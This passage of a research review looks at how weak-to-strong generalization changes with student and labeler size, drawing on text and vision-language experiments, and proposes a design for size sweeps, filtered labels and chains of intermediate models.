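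A falling PGR doesn't mean that larger students do worse, since their ceilings are also higher. When a larger student replaces a smaller one, PGR rises only if

increase in student's score / increase in ceiling > PGR of the smaller student

On chess, the students' accuracy flattened out as the size gap grew, and so PGR fell.

### Why the direction depends on the task

Burns and colleagues suggest that a student does best when the task is already salient to it, meaning that pretraining has given it a clear internal representation of the task. Their prompting experiments on seven language tasks fit this. Most models did badly when prompted with no examples or with five, but the largest did far better. The largest students also did about as well with five examples labeled by the weak model as after ordinary fine-tuning on weak labels. Five examples can't teach a model much, so they probably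 served mainly to indicate the task. If so, a larger student needs less from its labeler, and the labeler's mistakes matter less.

Chess labels also carry less information. The labeler gave only the move it chose, and a puzzle has many possible wrong moves. On the language tasks, the labeler gave a probability for each of two answers. Burns and colleagues didn't vary these features separately, so we don't know which of them makes PGR fall.

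Preference labels for images could resemble either the language tasks or the preference task, depending on what the labeler judges. If it ranks whole responses by quality, as in LLaVA-Critic, the task is close to predicting human preferences between chatbot responses, where PGR was about 10% and a larger student didn't help much. If it checks single claims, as in RLAIF-V, it answers yes-or-no questions and gives probabilities, as on the language tasks. A rising PGR is more plausible there, because a large vision-language model probably already represents whether a photograph contains a clock. Captions look more like chess, because the labeler writes one long answer without a confidence score.

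These comparisons cover only the form of the labels. The students in the text experiments also answered the same kind of question as their labelers, while a vision-language student trained on preferences writes descriptions.

### The student's head start also grows

Burns and colleagues' PGR curves don't show how well each student did before training. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) reports this for two families of text models. In each family, the smallest model labeled training data for itself and the larger models. The table gives average accuracy on five sets of multiple-choice questions about science and everyday situations. The last column is what the paper calls "recovery", and the PGRs are calculated from the paper's scores.

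| Student | Untuned student (%) | Trained student (%) | Ceiling (%) | PGR | Training gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *OLMo2, labeler 43.1%* | | | | | |
| 1B | 43.1 | 49.0 | 49.6 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 7B | 65.1 | 69.3 | 73.8 | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| 13B | 73.8 | 74.7 | 81.2 | 0.83 | 0.12 |
| *Qwen3, labeler 52.6%* | | | | | |
| 0.6B | 52.6 | 59.2 | 61.9 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 1.7B | 69.1 | 74.0 | 74.8 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
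| 4B | 72.0 | 78.5 | 80.6 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| 8B | 77.3 | 83.8 | 85.2 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| 14B | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.0 | 0.97 | 0.87 |

The OLMo2 students' PGR falls only slightly with size, but the benefit of the labels almost disappears. The 13B student scored 30 points above its labeler before training on any labels. The labels added 0.9 points, while correct labels would have added 7.4. In the Qwen3 family, the labels produced at least three quarters of the gain from correct labels in every student larger than the labeler. The method and questions were the same, so an evaluator's conclusion could depend on which family they tested.

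The two families also show opposite trends on chess. Between the smallest and largest students, PGR fell from 0.67 to 0.38 with OLMo2 and rose from 0.46 to 0.95 with Qwen3, so the task alone doesn't determine whether PGR rises or falls with student size. The Qwen3 result needs caution because the labeler solved only 6.9% of the test puzzles, while its 14B student solved 38.1%. Every model scored zero before training, so part of the gain may come from learning how to write an answer.

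### What "larger" means for a vision-language model

The size ratio, which is the student's size divided by the labeler's, depends on whether size means parameters or pretraining compute. A student with 32 billion parameters has 8 times as many as a labeler with 4 billion. If developers pretrained both on the same amount of text, the ratio in compute is also about 8. If they scaled the text in proportion to the parameters, it is about 64. Both ratios are under two orders of magnitude, while the experiments by Burns and colleagues spanned seven, so their results for the widest gaps are weak evidence about such a pair.

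A model's parameter count also doesn't measure how much it has learned. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested hundreds of pretraining checkpoints from two families of text models, Pythia and OLMo. Only students from later in pretraining beat their labelers. A model has the same number of parameters throughout pretraining, so the change came from what it had learned.

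Their theory gives a reason. In a simplified mathematical model, the student is a direction in space and the truth is another direction. If the distance between them is r, the weak labels pull the student toward the truth with a strength of at least

μr² − φr

Here μ describes how strongly correct labels would pull the student, and φ limits how far the labeler's mistakes can distort that pull. The expression is positive only when r is greater than φ/μ. Training is therefore certain to help until the student gets that close, after which the labeler's mistakes can stop it. The result holds only if the student starts fairly near the truth, and pretraining is what puts it there. A student that starts in a random direction makes no progress in this model, even with correct labels. (Other kinds of student can manage without pretraining. Guo and colleagues' image classifiers started from random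 weights and still beat their labelers.)

Vision-language models add a further problem because their vision encoders and language models can differ in size independently. Wang and colleagues, who tested both models on AMBER, list LLaVA-1.5 13B with a vision encoder of 0.4 billion parameters and CogVLM with a 7B language model and an encoder of 4.7 billion. LLaVA-1.5 13B is larger in total, but its encoder is less than a tenth the size of CogVLM's. In AMBER's captioning task, 7.0% of the objects LLaVA-1.5 13B mentioned were hallucinated, compared with 5.6% for CogVLM, which also mentioned more of the real objects. LLaVA-1.5 13B was more accurate on the yes-or-no questions, at 72.2% against 69.0%.

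### Does a larger language model hallucinate less?

If both models have the same encoder, a larger student's only advantage is its larger language model. The table shows results for model families in which the language model grows. The POPE results come from *NoLan* (Ren, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which tested the same LLaVA-1.5 models with two different question templates and settings. None of these models was trained on a smaller model's labels, so the results measure the student's advantage before it trains on such labels.

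| Family and test | 7B | 13B | 33B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, hallucinated objects in long captions (%), Zhai and colleagues | 25.3 | 23.8 | 21.8 |
| LLaVA, real objects mentioned (%), Zhai and colleagues | 33.6 | 33.6 | 31.3 |
| InstructBLIP, hallucinated objects in long captions (%), Zhai and colleagues | 22.3 | 16.7 | – |
| InstructBLIP, real objects mentioned (%), Zhai and colleagues | 29.8 | 33.6 | – |
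| MiniGPT-4, hallucinated objects on AMBER (%), Wang and colleagues | 13.6 | 14.3 | – |
| LLaVA-1.5, hallucinated objects on AMBER (%), Wang and colleagues | 7.8 | 7.0 | – |
| LLaVA-1.5, POPE accuracy (%), Ren and colleagues | 81.4 | 81.9 | – |
| LLaVA-1.5, POPE accuracy with the other template (%), Ren and colleagues | 64.9 | 63.8 | – |

InstructBLIP improved clearly, hallucinating fewer objects and mentioning more real ones. The other families changed little or inconsistently. Zhai and colleagues conclude that the size of the language model isn't a primary factor in hallucination. Their caption test has only 100 images, so some of the small differences may be noise.

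Image resolution had a larger effect than model size. When Zhai and colleagues gave a 13B LLaVA model images at 112, 224 and 336 pixels a side, the share of hallucinated objects fell from 21.7% to 19.3% to 16.0%. Going from a 7B to a 33B language model lowered the share by 3.5 points, about the same as going from 224 to 336 pixels. If a student processes sharper images than its labeler, the gains from resolution could therefore be mistaken for gains from size.

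The question template affected accuracy on POPE much more than model size did. Switching templates and settings changed the 7B model's accuracy by about 16 points, while going from 7B to 13B changed it by about one point.

Ren and colleagues blame object errors mainly on the language model's tendency to predict words that usually go together. Removing the image changed LLaVA-1.5's word probabilities less on POPE questions it got wrong than on those it got right. Their method runs the model with and without the image and amplifies the changes the image makes to those probabilities. This raised POPE accuracy from 81.4% to 85.5% for the 7B model and from 81.9% to 87.0% for the 13B model, so the larger model's lead grew from 0.5 to 1.5 points. The tendency to predict familiar word combinations may have hidden part of the larger model's advantage, in which case training might bring it out.

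Their evidence that the encoder is not at fault is weaker. On the questions LLaVA-1.5 got wrong, its CLIP encoder judged whether the object was present with 83% accuracy. But the published precision and recall imply that the object was present in about 82% of these cases, so always answering "yes" would have done almost as well. When the object was absent, CLIP was right only about 15% of the time. A larger language model can't correct such errors if the encoder never supplied the information.

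### What happens with a weaker labeler

RLAIF-V offers the clearest vision-language evidence on the effect of changing the labeler's size rather than the student's. Yu and colleagues trained the same 7B student on preferences from a 34B labeler and then from a 12B one. Both labelers are larger than the student.

| Labeler | Pairs people agreed with (%) | Responses with a hallucination (%) | Hallucinated objects (%) | AMBER accuracy (%) | AMBER F1 |
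|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned student) | – | 54.5 | 27.8 | 73.5 | 77.7 |
| 12B | 90.0 | 33.0 | 17.5 | 75.2 | 78.2 |
| 34B | 96.7 | 20.6 | 10.4 | 80.5 | 86.0 |
| 12B labeler's gain as a share of the 34B's | | 63% | 59% | 24% | 6% |

The hallucination columns come from Object HalBench. With the smaller labeler, the share of pairs that people disagreed with rose from 3.3% to 10%. The student kept about 60% of the improvement on Object HalBench, but a quarter or less on AMBER's yes-or-no questions. In the text study *Learning Where It Matters*, flipping 10% of preference labels at random lowered a model's reward accuracy by only one point. The larger loss here may mean that the 12B model's mistakes followed a pattern the student could learn, though the two experiments measure different things.

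We can't attribute the whole loss to size, because the two labelers come from different model families. The 12B model answers AMBER's questions better than the 34B model does (86.5% to 81.4%), but it produced worse preference pairs and a smaller gain on AMBER. Evaluators should therefore check a labeler's labels, since its benchmark scores can mislead.

One further experiment included a student slightly larger than the labeler. Yu and colleagues trained four other models, including LLaVA 1.5 13B, on preference data from the first round of training their 12B model, which had written and judged the responses itself. The data reduced hallucination in other models, in some cases by more than in the 12B model.

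The size ratio for LLaVA 1.5 13B is only about 1.1, so this experiment hardly tests a small labeler. It also has no ceiling model and no arm in which the 13B model judges its own responses. The result does suggest that a student can learn from preference pairs made from another model's responses, which would let a size sweep take much less compute. But such pairs may be less effective than pairs made from the student's own responses. The human-labeled RLHF-V pairs, which came from other models' responses, reduced the 7B student's hallucinations much less than RLAIF-V did, and Yu and colleagues think this is because those models made different mistakes. Whether one set of pairs can serve students of every size probably depends on how similar the students' mistakes are.

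### Designing a sweep for vision-language models

An evaluator could build a set of models from one family of language models, such as the five Qwen3 sizes from 0.6B to 14B in the table above. Each would use the same frozen vision encoder, image resolution and image training data, but have its own connector. If the encoder were not frozen, some students might improve theirs during training, which would mix the effect of a better encoder with that of a larger language model.

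With a 0.4B encoder, the smallest model has 1.0 billion parameters and the largest has 14.4 billion. The largest is then 14 times the size of the smallest, or 23 times if only the language models are counted, so the report should give both ratios.

The experiment needs two sweeps:

- **Fixed labeler:** the 0.6B model labels for all five students. This measures the effect of the student's size.
- **Fixed student:** all five models label for the 14B student. This measures how much a better labeler helps.

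The two sweeps share one pair, so there are nine pairs. Training each with three random seeds gives 27 students, and training five sizes of ceiling model with three seeds each adds 15 more models. Any pair in which a model labels its own training data gives the self-labeling baseline. Students with shuffled labels are worth training for at least the smallest and largest sizes.

Seeds matter because the effects of size can be small. In the maths experiments by Uzunoğlu and colleagues, the same 8B student trained on correct labels scored 27.4%, 28.7% and 28.4% in three arms. A difference of about one percentage point between sizes would be hard to distinguish from this variation.

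Those experiments also show how PGR can mislead when the labeler varies. The student was always the 8B Qwen3 model, which scored 18.9% before training with reinforcement learning.

| Labeler | Labeler's score (%) | Student's score (%) | Ceiling (%) | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 4.3 | 26.0 | 27.4 | 0.94 |
| 4B | 10.9 | 27.2 | 28.7 | 0.92 |
| 8B (the student itself) | 18.9 | 26.8 | 28.4 | 0.83 |

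PGR is highest for the worst labeler, although that labeler's student has the lowest score. A weak labeler widens the gap between labeler and ceiling, which is PGR's denominator, and the untuned student's score is already most of the way to the ceiling. In the sweep over students, the denominator grows because the ceiling rises. The evaluator should therefore plot the four scores (labeler, untuned student, trained student and ceiling) against size for both sweeps, and put PGR and the training gain recovered in a second panel.

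Students overfit to the labels mainly when the size gap is large, so if every student trains for the same number of steps, some of the apparent effect of size will come from overfitting. Stopping each student when it does best on held-out labels from the labeler reduces this problem.

To give every student the same preference labels, all the students can train on one shared set of pairs. The evaluator should then repeat the smallest and largest cases with pairs that each student wrote. If the large student does much better when trained on its own pairs, the shared pairs were limiting its performance.

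Repeating the fixed-labeler sweep in a second model family would show whether the trend is general, since it did not hold across both OLMo2 and Qwen3. A smaller experiment could separate the effects of language model size and image resolution by testing two sizes at two resolutions each. If the large student beats its labeler only at the higher resolution, the extra language-model parameters do not explain its better grounding.

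### Chains of intermediate models

When a student is much larger than its labeler and the results are poor, a developer can train in several steps. A small model labels data for a slightly larger one, which then labels data for a larger one still. Burns and colleagues call this bootstrapping. On chess, they used two intermediate models, for three rounds of training. PGR improved, especially for the larger students, and accuracy kept rising with student size where it had flattened out without bootstrapping.

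In preliminary experiments, chains gave only small improvements on the language tasks and none on predicting human preferences. This makes sense, because a chain replaces one big step with several small ones, and small steps had a higher PGR only on chess. An evaluator can therefore use the fixed-labeler sweep to decide whether to try a chain. If small gaps don't give clearly better results than large ones, a chain won't help much.

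Uzunoğlu and colleagues combined chains with a filter for bad labels. The filter, which they call a trust function, is a small neural network that uses the labeler's internal activations at the end of its answer to predict whether the answer is correct. They trained it on questions with known answers, then kept only the labels it scored highest. On chess, about 95% of the labels it kept from the 0.6B Qwen3 model were correct. The table gives the share of puzzles that students of three sizes solved.

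| Training | 4B student (%) | 8B student (%) | 14B student (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels from the 0.6B model, unfiltered | 27.0 | 33.7 | 38.1 |
| Chain, unfiltered | 30.1 | 34.2 | 39.1 |
| Labels from the 0.6B model, filtered | 35.4 | 38.0 | 44.1 |
| Labels from the 8B model, filtered | – | – | 46.1 |
| Chain, filtered | 36.9 | 40.1 | 48.2 |
| Correct labels | 36.2 | 37.0 | 40.0 |

Most of the improvement came from the filter. For the 14B student, adding the filter to a single step gained 6.0 points, and the chain gained another 4.1. Without the filter, the chain gained only 1.0 point. A single step from the 8B model reached 46.1%, so part of the filtered chain's advantage is available without a chain.

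The filtered students beat the model trained on correct labels partly because they trained on different puzzles. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained the 14B student on the puzzles that the filter had picked from the 0.6B model's output, but with correct moves. It solved 43.6%, close to the 44.1% it reached with the small model's moves and well above the 40.0% it reached when trained on randomly chosen puzzles with correct moves. A ceiling model should therefore train on the same examples as the student, or PGR will reflect the choice of examples as well as the quality of the labels.

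The filter can also help a student that gains little from ordinary weak labels. In the multiple-choice experiments, the OLMo2 13B student recovered only 12% of the gain from correct labels when trained on ordinary weak labels, but 96% when trained on filtered ones. The decline with size in that family was therefore due to the labels, not to the larger student being unable to learn.

However, the filter needs correct labels for training, and on chess these came from the same collection of puzzles as the test. It worked on new sets of questions in the same format but did worse when the format changed, for example from multiple choice to chess. A filter for vision-language labels would probably need training on human-checked claims about images, in the same format as the claims the labeler judges.

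Filtering would also tend to select easy cases. In chess, it favoured puzzles with lower difficulty ratings. If a filter for image claims kept mostly large, obvious objects, the student would get few labels on the fine details where it most needs help. The evaluator can compare the kinds of claim present before and after filtering. A test set like ITHV, which separates obvious errors from elusive ones, can then show whether the student improved on both.

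A chain of vision-language models might run from a 4B labeler through an 8B model to a 32B student. The chain should have to beat three simpler baselines: the 4B model labeling directly for the student, the untuned 8B model labeling for the student, and the student labeling for itself. If all the models share a vision encoder, adding steps won't fix errors caused by details the encoder misses.
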